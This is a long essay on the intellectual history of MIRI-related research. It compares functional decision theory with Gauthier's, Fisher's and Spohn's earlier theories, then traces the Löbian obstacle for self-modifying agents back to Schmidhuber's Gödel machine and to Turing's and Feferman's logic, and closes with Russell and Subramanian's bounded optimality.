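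Schwarz's complaint about predecessors takes up three sentences of a long report. He names two older theories that he finds very similar to FDT, the one in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory. Cases like the twins and blackmail motivated both, and the paper mentioned neither. Schwarz asked for an explanation of how FDT relates to them. The public version of the paper lists a 1994 article by Gauthier among ideas "reminiscent of FDT", along with work by Dai, Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn, but the list doesn't include the comparison Schwarz wanted.

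A second objection also bears on originality. Many philosophers define CDT as the theory that evaluates an act by what would happen if you chose it. Much of the paper reads as if FDT used the same definition and differed only about what would happen, so that if you took one box, you would find a million in it. Schwarz argues that on this reading FDT is a special case of CDT rather than an alternative to it.

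The reading fails elsewhere in the paper. Under FDT, you should refuse a blackmailer partly because, if your function output "refuse", you probably would not face blackmail. The value of refusing therefore depends on situations in which there is nothing to refuse, which is not true under any standard version of CDT. FDT is more original on this second reading, but also harder to defend.

Schwarz also argues that FDT is wrong. Suppose a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would save you from ruin, and the blackmailer is very good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay. Under FDT, it can be right to refuse and be ruined. Schwarz calls this insane because you can no longer avoid the blackmail, though he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also disputes that FDT agents do better than CDT agents. He accepts that they receive fewer threats, but argues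 that among people who have already been threatened, those who follow CDT do better.

A designer who wants cooperative agents could also give them different values. If Twinky cared about the clone's sentence as much as her own, she would try to minimize their combined sentence. If the clone stays silent, that total is 2 years if she stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, it is 10 years either way. She could therefore follow CDT and stay silent. This is a good point about agents in general, but it does not tell a selfish Twinky what to do.

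### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to keep agreements. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for itself given what others do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people it expects to cooperate, as long as cooperation leaves it better off than if nobody cooperated. Gauthier compared these as dispositions and held that acting on the best disposition is rational even when another act would leave the agent better off.

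Constrained maximisers do well only if people can partly read one another. Suppose that everyone Twinky might meet is a constrained maximiser and that Schwarz's prison sentences apply. If Twinky is one too, she and her partner recognise each other with probability *p* and serve one year each, and otherwise they each serve five. Her expected sentence is 5 − 4*p* years. If she is a straightforward maximiser, she fools her partner with probability *q* and goes free, and otherwise she serves five years. Her expected sentence is then 5 − 5*q* years. She does better as a constrained maximiser when *p* is more than 1.25 times *q*.

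Gauthier and FDT disagree about what Twinky should do if her partner will stay silent out of kindness, whatever she is like. Gauthier's constrained maximiser expects her partner to cooperate, so she stays silent too and serves a year. An FDT agent sees that her partner's choice does not depend on her decision function, so she confesses and goes free.

The 1994 article also differs from FDT on whether to carry out a failed threat. Gauthier held there that you should continue with a plan only if you still expect to do better than if you had never adopted it. Someone whose one-off threat has failed to deter an enemy therefore has no reason to carry it out if doing so would leave the threatener much worse off. FDT can require carrying it out if the enemy's behaviour depended on a prediction of what the agent would do.

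LessWrong users had heard about Gauthier long before the FDT paper. The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, identified Yudkowsky's position with Gauthier's. Yudkowsky had proposed to work out what is reasonable by looking at which agents leave with the most money. Chappell answered with an argument that Derek Parfit had made against Gauthier. In Chappell's version, Tom always carries out his threats, and he makes his neighbour Joe shine his shoes by threatening to blow them both up. Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, and Tom, who can see this, leaves him alone. Then Tom slips up and threatens him again, Joe ignores the threat, and both die. Chappell concludes that the disposition was a good one to acquire, but that this does not make it a good idea to act on it.

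### Fisher's critical point

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Fisher presents his theory as a repair of Gauthier's view. He thinks intuitions about cases cannot settle the dispute with CDT, so he argues instead that his theory better serves the purposes for which people use the notion of rationality.

His theory evaluates dispositions from a "critical point", the last natural opportunity for the agent's dispositions to take shape before the choice. In Newcomb's problem, this point comes before the agent encounters the predictor. Being disposed to take one box from then on would cause the predictor to put the million in, so taking one box is rational.

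A reader told Yudkowsky about this theory while he was still working on timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky objected that a predictor might have examined the universe long before the agent's critical point. No disposition that the agent formed could then cause the prediction, so Fisher's theory might recommend taking both boxes. The reader replied that Fisher puts the critical point early enough, and that whoever made the agent might also have had dispositions. This reply works for the ordinary version of the problem, but it is less convincing for a prediction made before anyone who could have shaped the agent existed. FDT avoids this difficulty because a function has the same output at all times.

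This longer reach also exposes FDT to an objection. Schwarz imagines someone deciding whether to have children, who is sure that having them would make their own life miserable but would rather be miserable than not exist. This person has reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the person would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A theory about the agent's own dispositions recommends having no children, which would make the person happier, because the person's disposition could not have affected their father.

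Commenters under Schwarz's report replied that the two choices are not really the same, because the father's existence did not depend on his own decision the way the child's does. Schwarz was willing to be corrected but wanted to see the theory properly applied. Without a rule for FDT's suppositions, it is hard to say who is right.

### Spohn's causal argument for one box

In "Reversing 30 Years of Discussion: Why Causal Decision Theorists Should One-Box" (2012), Spohn observes that a person's beliefs, desires and intentions make up a decision situation, which causes the act. Most versions of CDT leave this situation out of the causal picture. Spohn includes it and lets the agent consider which state of mind it would be best to decide from. In Newcomb's problem this state causes both the act and the prediction, so a person can intend to take one box on causal grounds.

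Spohn's theory and FDT both evaluate something that comes before the act. In Spohn's theory it is a state of mind, which has a place in the causal order, while in FDT it is a function, which has none. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people and aliens on different sides of the universe who independently arrive at the same decision theory. If each had to choose whether to cooperate with the other, the choices would be linked under FDT but not under a causal theory, however much of the agent's psychology it included, because there is no causal connection between them.

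MIRI researchers knew this work as well. The references of their paper *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) already include Spohn's article and Meacham's.

### Death on Mount Olympus

*The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in the field, did publish a paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), in May 2020. Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein had presented it at a workshop in Seattle in May 2017, and MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced its acceptance.

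Its main new example is a case in which the best option looks worst to a causal theorist. Death, a perfect predictor, decides in advance where to look for you, tells you that he is coming tomorrow and cannot change his destination. You die only if he finds you. You can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping is worth $1,000 to you. If you die on Olympus you get to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501. The payoffs in dollars are:

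| Your choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, at least one city is better than Olympus. A CDT agent therefore goes to one of the cities, where Death is waiting, and gets nothing. An FDT agent reasons that Death's destination depends on the agent's own decision function, so only the outcomes where they meet are possible. It chooses Olympus and gets 500. EDT also recommends Olympus, because the choice is evidence of where Death will be.

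The manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* handles its predecessors a little better than the rejected paper. It names Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier's 1994 article as sources of related ideas, and allows in a note that Spohn's "very non-standard version" of CDT may escape the Olympus example. It does not mention Fisher. It acknowledges but does not fill the central gap, which is that FDT needs both an account of logically impossible suppositions and a measure of similarity between algorithms. The journal's acceptance shows that philosophers would publish the idea when it came with a new argument and a statement of what was missing.

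### A bomb in the box

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in 2019 to help explain why the rationality community took FDT more seriously than academic decision theorists did. He knew of little public discussion of FDT by those academics apart from Schwarz's report.

In MacAskill's best-known case, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted "right", and you can see the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your choice.

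FDT recommends taking the left box. If your function outputs "left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw it and put no bomb there, so you save $100. The risk of burning is one in 10²⁴, so the saving outweighs it unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that you know exactly what each box will do to you, so any plausible theory should tell you to take the one with the better outcome. This is close to Parfit's argument against Gauthier, though death is less likely and more painful in MacAskill's case.

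MacAskill's other objections concern when a prediction counts as depending on your decision function. A predictor might rely on knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She does not run anything like your algorithm, so FDT would seem to treat the link between your choice and her prediction as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Levinstein and Soares accept this for a predictor who goes by eye colour. MacAskill thinks this loses much of the theory's appeal, because the intuition for taking one box never depended on how the predictor worked.

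MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a thing is running. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. It computes a different function from ours if the sign means the same thing there, but the same function if the convention is reversed. Whether your choice and the prediction are linked could then depend on how somebody reads the symbols. FDT's supporters need an answer to this. Gauthier and Fisher don't, because a disposition to take one box is the same however anyone describes the computation behind it.

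Defenders have not conceded, and the forum post of August 2025 was still putting many such critiques down to confusion.

### How much of FDT was new

The idea of evaluating what lies behind an act, and then acting accordingly, was in print by 1986. Yudkowsky's early advice to start from the agents who get rich is close enough to Gauthier's test for dispositions to be fairly called a reinvention. FDT is a different theory, as the cases of the kind partner, the unborn agent and the distant aliens show. Its distinctive results come from treating the choice as the output of a function, which Dai had already done in UDT. The FDT papers added a compact formula, a systematic comparison with CDT and EDT, and the Olympus example.

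By 2017, proponents of functional decision theory almost certainly knew of the related literature. Yudkowsky had discussed Fisher's theory, Chappell had named Gauthier on the forum, and MIRI had cited Spohn and Meacham in 2015. They did not explain how their theory differed from related ones, which is poor scholarship but not rediscovery.

The omission contributed to the rejection, though Schwarz gives unclear and inaccurate presentation as the main reason. It probably also left the theory less well defended. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act in advance, it is rational to behave as though you had. Parfit had attacked the same step in Gauthier's work, and Gauthier had changed his view by 1994. If Yudkowsky and Soares had started from that exchange, they would have had to answer the bomb case before MacAskill thought of it.

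## Agents that trust their successors, the Gödel machine and the logic of reflection

An AI that can rewrite its own code must judge a new program before running it. It cannot foresee everything a smarter successor will do, so it needs a general reason to expect the successor's choices to be good. MIRI researchers studied this problem using agents that act only on proofs, and they soon met an obstacle in a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which they cited. But Jürgen Schmidhuber had already designed a program that rewrites itself based on proofs, and logicians since Alan Turing had studied how far a reasoner can justify trusting its own reasoning.

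### Löb's theorem

Let *T* be a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. *T* can express statements about its own proofs, because a proof is a finite list of symbols and a number can encode it. Write □*P* for "*P* is provable in *T*" and *T* ⊢ *P* for "*T* proves *P*". Anyone who relies on *T* believes that if *T* proves something, it is true. One might hope that *T* could prove this too, in the form □*P* → *P* for every statement *P*. Löb's theorem rules that out:

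if *T* ⊢ □*P* → *P*, then *T* ⊢ *P*.

So *T* proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*" only in cases where it proves *P* anyway.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves □*P* → *P*, and add "not *P*" to *T* as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that *P* is not provable in *T*. This is equivalent to the enlarged theory being consistent, because *T* proves *P* exactly when adding "not *P*" leads to a contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which means that *T* proves *P*.

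### An agent that acts only on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but not fully trusted component, the suggester, may propose a different action, but must attach a proof in *T* that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the proposed action if a simple verifier finds the proof valid, and otherwise takes the default.

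It is easy to see from outside that this agent does at least as well as the default. Either it takes the default, or it has a proof that its action is no worse, and we believe what *T* proves. Now suppose the agent considers replacing itself with a version that has a better suggester and the same *T*. It would like to repeat our argument about the new version. To do so it has to get from "*T* proves that this action is good" to "this action is good" for every action the successor might take, before it knows which one that will be. If *G*(*a*) means that action *a* is at least as good as the successor's default, the agent needs

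*T* ⊢ □*G*(*a*) → *G*(*a*) for every *a*.

By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove *G*(*a*) for every *a*, meaning that no action, however destructive, is worse than the default. We would not want an agent to use such a theory. The Löbian obstacle is that an agent with a sound theory cannot complete the argument, so it rejects a rewrite that changes almost nothing.

Simply letting the agent trust itself causes a different problem. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice a moment later with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed. It concludes that waiting is fine, so it waits. Every later self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

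Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Because of the obstacle, an agent that relies on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button. A good solution has to let an agent approve safe successors without letting it put things off forever.

### Theories that can vouch only for weaker ones

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), after refining the work at two MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. The forum announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains that a tiling agent approves the construction of agents much like itself, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

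Löb's theorem does not stop a theory from proving that a weaker theory is reliable. Let *T*₀ be ZFC. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with extra axioms which say that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same axioms about *T*₁, and so on. More exactly, *T*ₙ₊₁ adds, for every formula *φ*,

for all *k*, if *T*ₙ proves *φ*(*k*), then *φ*(*k*).

An agent that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, which can approve one that uses *T*₅. After seven rewrites, the agent reaches *T*₀ and cannot justify another. Nor can an agent approve a successor that uses a stronger theory. Everything *T*₆ proves is also provable in *T*₇, so if *T*₆ proved that all theorems of *T*₇ are true, it would also prove that all its own theorems are true.

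Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found ways to keep the chain going. In one, every agent uses the same theory, which contains a symbol *κ* for an unspecified natural number. An axiom says that if *κ* is above 0 and the theory proves *φ*(*κ*), then *φ*(*κ* − 1) is true. The axiom has no effect when *κ* is 0. When *κ* is 1, it requires only that the theorems be true for 0, when *κ* is 2, only that they be true for 1, and so on, so no contradiction arises. Each approval lowers *κ* by 1, but because *κ* has no stated value, no agent ever finds that it has reached 0.

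In a separate result, Benja Fallenstein gives an infinite sequence of true theories, each of which proves the next reliable about a limited class of statements. Each of these statements says that a condition a computer could check, such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world", holds at every time *t*. Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of expected utility can take this form if the agent gives less weight to later moments when adding up utility over time, and if a computer can calculate all the quantities involved. An agent could then justify an unlimited series of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares still regarded a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

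### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The suggester and verifier closely resemble the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, had described ten years earlier in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine starts with two programs. The first interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The second searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its starting code, what is known of the environment, and a utility function, typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life.

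The searcher writes a candidate replacement program and looks for a proof that

*u*(switch to the replacement now) > *u*(keep the present code).

If it finds one in time, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher itself.

The search divides its time among small programs that write proofs. Each program *w* has an initial probability *P*(*w*). In phase *i*, the searcher runs every program whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱ × *P*(*w*) steps. A program with probability 1/8 first runs in phase 3, for one step, and by phase 10 it can run for 128 steps. If some program would find the proof quickly, the whole search takes at most a constant multiple of that program's time. The constant grows with 1/*P*(*w*), so it can be enormous. Schmidhuber replies that the machine can later improve the searcher too.

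According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the utility function is formal and the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. The proof is short. Keeping the present code includes continuing to search and making any better rewrite found later, so a proof that switching now is better already covers those alternatives.

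The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, and it compares switching only with waiting, not with the best program anyone could write. It also assumes only that the machine's axioms are consistent, when they need to be true. A machine with consistent but false axioms could prove that a harmful rewrite was useful. Such axioms are possible because, if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the false axiom that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent.

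Schmidhuber says that Gödel's results limit the machine, which has to ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. This does not worry him, because without such a proof "humans cannot do much either". His reply is weak, since engineers constantly adopt changes because they did well in tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, tests its rewrites on programming tasks instead of proving that they are useful. Amin, however, argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in software verification and large language models makes it worth requiring proofs for self-modifications.

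### Does the Gödel machine meet the obstacle?

Yudkowsky (2004) raised this question only a year after Schmidhuber's first version, in a mailing-list thread about "a difficulty with AI reflectivity". He argued that before a Gödel machine could switch to a new proof verifier, it would have to prove that whatever the verifier accepts is true.

Dai replied that this was more than the machine had to prove. A new verifier is meant to work faster, so the machine need only prove that the new one accepts exactly what the old one does. Yudkowsky answered that Schmidhuber's test is about expected utility, and that doing the same thing faster is not always an improvement. If a machine keeps pressing a button that gives it an electric shock, doubling its speed gives it twice as many shocks. So to show that speed helps, a machine has to assume that what it is doing works.

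Yudkowsky also suggested a repair in which the machine could use one test for rewriting its verifier and another for rewriting everything else. This would make parts of the design permanent, which would weaken Schmidhuber's claim that the machine can rewrite all of itself.

LessWrong readers discussed the same problem in 2011, in the thread *AI reflection problem*. One supported Dai's solution. Another objected that it would let an AI copy its theorem prover but not the decision rule under which it had accepted the copy. A third asked whether a Gödel machine would ever rewrite itself. Schmidhuber's paper includes an easy case, an environment in which pressing a lever forever earns the maximum reward. The machine can prove that it should switch to a program that only presses the lever. But the third reader found no convincing reason to expect the search to succeed in harder cases, and thought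 Löb's theorem was only one of many possible obstacles.

Fallenstein and Soares gave the fullest version of the argument in 2014. They treat a Gödel machine as a suggester and a verifier whose default is to remain a Gödel machine, and they find two difficulties. The first is that, to become another Gödel machine with the same axioms, the machine has to show that any rewrites the new machine makes based on its own proofs will be good. This runs into the Löbian obstacle.

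The other difficulty is that the machine must compare a rewrite with keeping its present code. The machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, it could prove anything, and might find a "proof" that led it to the best possible policy. Since it cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that a given rewrite is strictly better than keeping its present code. This is a problem for Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which depends on the same comparison.

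The argument shows that a natural line of proof fails, but a Gödel machine may still be able to rewrite itself. The rewrite in the lever case can still be justified. The new program does not act on any further proofs, so the machine can work out what it will do without trusting it, and carrying on can only delay the maximum reward. Rewriting the proof searcher is harder. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines is worth the negligible time the change takes. But if the machine will go on acting on what the searcher proves, Yudkowsky's shock example applies, and the machine needs a reason to think that reaching its conclusions sooner is good.

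Schmidhuber's general answer in the 2003 paper is that some useful rewrites will always lack proofs. He illustrates this with deliberately awkward environments and utility functions. The later criticism is that the same problem affects modest, obviously safe rewrites, which a self-improving machine would constantly have reason to make.

Bas Steunebrink, a member of his group who was building a Gödel machine at IDSIA and consulting MIRI about it, took the issue seriously. In MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), he listed the implications of Löb's theorem among the "possible theoretical hurdles" and cited Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. He was not optimistic about starting an "ultimate algorithm" and waiting for results. He thought developers might have to test and correct a growing system much as adults do with children.

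### What the logicians had worked out

Logicians had long known how to strengthen a theory by adding a statement that the theory is trustworthy. In his work on ordinal logics, published in 1939, Turing began with a theory, added the axiom that it is consistent, then added the axiom that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on. After infinitely many steps, one can combine all the axioms and start again, so the stages continue past the counting numbers into the infinite ordinals. Turing showed that every true statement of the form "all numbers have this checkable property" becomes provable soon after the first infinite stage, if one describes the stage suitably. But choosing a suitable description can require already knowing whether the statement is true.

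Solomon Feferman extended this in 1962. He used stronger additions called reflection principles, which say that whatever the previous theory proves is true, and not merely that it is consistent. One of them is

for all *k*, if the theory proves *φ*(*k*), then *φ*(*k*).

With this principle, Feferman showed that every true statement of arithmetic is provable at some stage, though again only along well-chosen paths. The same principle leads from *T*ₙ to *T*ₙ₊₁ in the tiling agents' ladder, which consists of the first few steps of Feferman's construction with set theory at the bottom.

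Turing and Feferman had therefore worked out how a reasoner can become stronger by trusting its present theory. They did not have to solve the agent's problem of handing over to a successor without becoming weaker. A logician can judge from outside the theory that each new axiom is reasonable, whereas an agent has to justify every move within its current theory.

Feferman's later work on autonomous progressions came closer to the agent's situation. In these progressions, a reasoner may move to a new stage only after proving, at an earlier stage, that the new one is legitimate. Feferman and Kurt Schütte each concluded that a predicativist, a mathematician of a cautious school, could reach every stage below an ordinal called Γ₀ in this way, but not Γ₀ itself.

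Nik Weaver disputed this in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* (2005) and *Is set theory indispensable?* (2009). For the limit to be exactly Γ₀, the mathematician must be able to infer *A* whenever a legitimate theory proves *A*, but must not accept the general statement that such inferences are always correct. Weaver argued that someone who saw that they would accept every case would also accept the general statement, and could then go past Γ₀. A tiling agent has a similar difficulty. It can check each proof a successor shows it, but it needs the general statement before it can build the successor.

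Dan Willard solved a different part of the problem by making theories weaker. From the 1990s he constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them because they include too little arithmetic for its proof to work. For example, they cannot prove that multiplying any two numbers always gives a number. A reader in the 2011 thread mentioned Willard's theories but was not looking to restrict a system's power in that way. The restriction would seriously limit an agent, since ordinary reasoning about what programs do relies heavily on multiplication. Consistency is also not enough for trust, because a consistent theory can prove false statements.

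### Weaver's answer to the tiling paper

In December 2013 Weaver attended a MIRI workshop on reflection in logic and wrote a response to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) begins with a machine that may act once it has proved a certain statement. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same theory to look for a proof, and the assistant reports that it has found one. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in the shared theory, so it can conclude that the statement is provable, but not that it is true. It therefore has to check the assistant's proof line by line, although it already knows that the check will succeed.

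One could tell the machine to accept "*A* is provable" as permission wherever it would accept *A*. This helps with the assistant but is not enough. The machine might prove "either *A*, or *A* is provable" without being able to prove either one separately, even though either one ought to permit the action.

Weaver's solution adds a predicate, "assertible", to the theory. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The theory includes the axiom that if *A*, then *A* is assertible, but not the converse. It also drops the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false, for statements that use the new predicate.

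The converse must be dropped because of the sentence *L*, which says "*L* is not assertible". If *L* holds, then *L* is assertible by the axiom, but also not assertible, because that is what *L* says. So the theory proves "not *L*". If the theory also contained "if *L* is assertible, then *L*", it would prove that *L* is not assertible, which is *L* itself, and so would be inconsistent. Without the converse, the argument proves only "not *L*".

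The resulting theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver showed that if the underlying arithmetic is true, the theory never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. He then lets the machine act on "*A* is assertible" whenever it could act on *A*. The machine can rely on its assistant because it can prove that whatever the assistant proves is assertible. It can also act on "either *A*, or *A* is provable", since *A* is assertible in both cases.

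Weaver said that this does not solve the main problem in the tiling paper. The machine can act on one particular statement that the assistant has proved, but an agent that builds a successor needs to approve in advance whatever the successor might decide to do. One way to avoid this problem is to let the second agent think but not act. If it must act, Weaver's solution uses an endless list of numbers *κ*₁, *κ*₂, *κ*₃, ..., each smaller than the one before. The first agent acts when it can prove that its action would make a statement true, namely "the goal will come about" with "it is assertible that" repeated *κ*₁ times in front of it. Its successor must prove the same with *κ*₂ repetitions. Trusting the successor's proof adds one repetition, which brings the total back to *κ*₁, so the first agent can approve.

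Ordinary whole numbers could not form such a list, because they would eventually reach zero. The theory is still consistent, since any one proof uses only finitely many of its axioms, and ordinary numbers can satisfy those. Weaver says Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions have a similar "nonstandard flavor", and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless one changes the problem.

### What MIRI knew, missed and added

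MIRI did not reinvent Löb's theorem or the Gödel machine. Yudkowsky found the obstacle by reading Schmidhuber. Fallenstein and Soares cite both Löb and Schmidhuber, and call their own architecture "very similar" to Schmidhuber's.

The treatment of the older logic, by contrast, fits the definition of reinvention quite well. Fallenstein and Soares credit the hierarchy of theories to the tiling paper, and their thirteen references include neither Turing nor Feferman, though the rule for moving up the hierarchy had been in print for half a century. The tiling paper does quote Weaver's 2005 article, which is largely a criticism of Feferman's progressions, so by 2013 the earlier work could be found through a source the paper quoted.

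In one clear case, knowing Feferman's paper would have saved effort. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a theory could prove "for every *n*, *A*(*n*)" whenever it proves "for every *n*, *A*(*n*) is provable". Weaver answered that no consistent theory of the usual kind can do this, using an argument he found in Feferman's 1962 article. Let *A*(*n*) say that *n* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. For any given *n*, either *A*(*n*) is true and a finite check proves it, or *n* encodes a proof of 0 = 1, in which case the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. This reasoning can be formalized in the theory, so the theory proves that every *A*(*n*) is provable. If it also proved "for every *n*, *A*(*n*)", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out for a consistent theory.

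Yudkowsky had looked for such help in the 2004 message, where he asked whether the existing literature contained anything on the problem. The next day he complained in another message that nobody can read "even a millionth of the relevant literature". In 2011 a forum reader similarly complained that people had to dig through seven-year-old mailing-list posts for questions that somebody could probably answer. When MIRI did invite logicians to a December workshop, Weaver had his paper ready by the 20th of that month.

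MIRI's main addition was to apply these results to agents that act and build other agents. Logicians already knew that a reasoner cannot prove its own theory sound. Weaver credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with observing that this limit is a more serious problem for a machine that needs a proof before it may act. The procrastination paradox adds a reason to be careful about removing the limit. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox also affects a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

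Later work moved further from proof. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions. MIRI's logical induction then gave a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but the paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, including several that follow versions of UDT.

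## Limited reasoning, bounded optimality and the value of computation

The agents in the last section act only on proofs, and finding a proof can take more time than they have. A real machine has to act at some point, even if its reasoning is unfinished. MIRI researchers wanted a theory of how to do this well. Economists and computer scientists had studied the question since the 1950s, and statisticians had solved part of it while studying weather forecasts.

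### When to stop thinking

The rule of maximising expected utility does not account for how long the calculation takes. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give the example of a chess program that will choose the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They call this calculative rationality, meaning that the program eventually returns what would have been the best choice when it started.

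The economist Herbert Simon proposed studying agents with limited time and reasoning ability, and named the subject bounded rationality. His best-known idea is satisficing, which means searching until you find an option that meets a standard you set in advance. Someone selling a house, for example, might accept the first offer above $300,000. Satisficing describes much real behaviour, and for some problems one can calculate the best standard. Russell and Subramanian object that satisficing gives no general method for designing an agent.

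In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary rationality from "type II" rationality, which maximises expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in their book *Do the Right Thing* (1991). They studied metareasoning, or deciding which computations are worth doing. They treated a computation as an action whose benefit is the improvement it brings to the agent's eventual choice.

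Suppose a chess program estimates that its best move is worth 10 and another move is worth 9. A deeper search would show that the second move is really worth either 7 or 11, with equal probability. If the program doesn't search, it plays the first move and gets 10. If it searches, it switches when it finds 11 and stays with the first move when it finds 7, so its expected result is ½ × 11 + ½ × 10 = 10.5. The search is worth making if its drawbacks, such as lost time on the clock, lower the expected result by less than 0.5.

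The search has value only because it might change which move the program plays. If it could only show that the rival move is worth 8.5 or 9.5, it would be worth nothing, because the program would play the first move either way. If the rival might be worth 3 or 15, its average would still be 9, but the search would be worth 2.5.

Estimating the value of a search is itself a computation that takes time, so one could ask whether that estimate is worth making, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald worked out parts of the metareasoning in advance so that a program could estimate the value of a computation quickly. Methods like this work well in practice, but there is no reason to think they are the best possible.

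### The best program for a given machine

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist, used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987 for making the best use of limited reasoning resources. Russell and Subramanian made it precise by changing what the designer optimises. They look for the best program, where others had looked for the best action or the best sequence of thoughts before one action. For a machine *M* and a class of environments **E**, a bounded-optimal program is

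*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all programs *l* that *M* can run,

where *V* is the expected utility of running *l* on *M* in those environments.

A chess computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2²⁶ bits, or about 67 million, so it has about 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs. At least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules, and any such program is bounded-optimal. This definition avoids the endless regress of reasoning about how to reason, because a program's results already reflect the time it spends on metareasoning. The best program may do a lot of metareasoning or none.

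Russell and Subramanian's main illustration is a machine that reads the address on each letter and must send it to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose the machine has three methods, with numbers taken from a small calculation of theirs. The fast method takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 on average, the middle one takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. When time runs out, the machine uses the best answer it has.

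If the next letter always arrives after 10 seconds, the machine should run only the slow method. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in those 10 seconds, the slow method finishes in time only 30 per cent of the time and scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. Running the fast method and then the middle method scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, and no other sequence does better. In simulations that used neural networks as the methods, the best sequence beat the best single network by about 7 per cent at six letters a minute, on the same hardware.

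Exact bounded optimality is usually too hard to achieve, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser, asymptotic version. It resembles the way computer scientists compare algorithms by how their running time grows, ignoring constant factors. Let *V*\*(*l*, *M*, *n*) be the worst result that program *l* gets on machine *M* in any environment of complexity *n*. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that

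*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*) for every program *l*′ and every *n* > *n*₀,

where *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster. A program that meets this standard needs only better hardware to match any rival.

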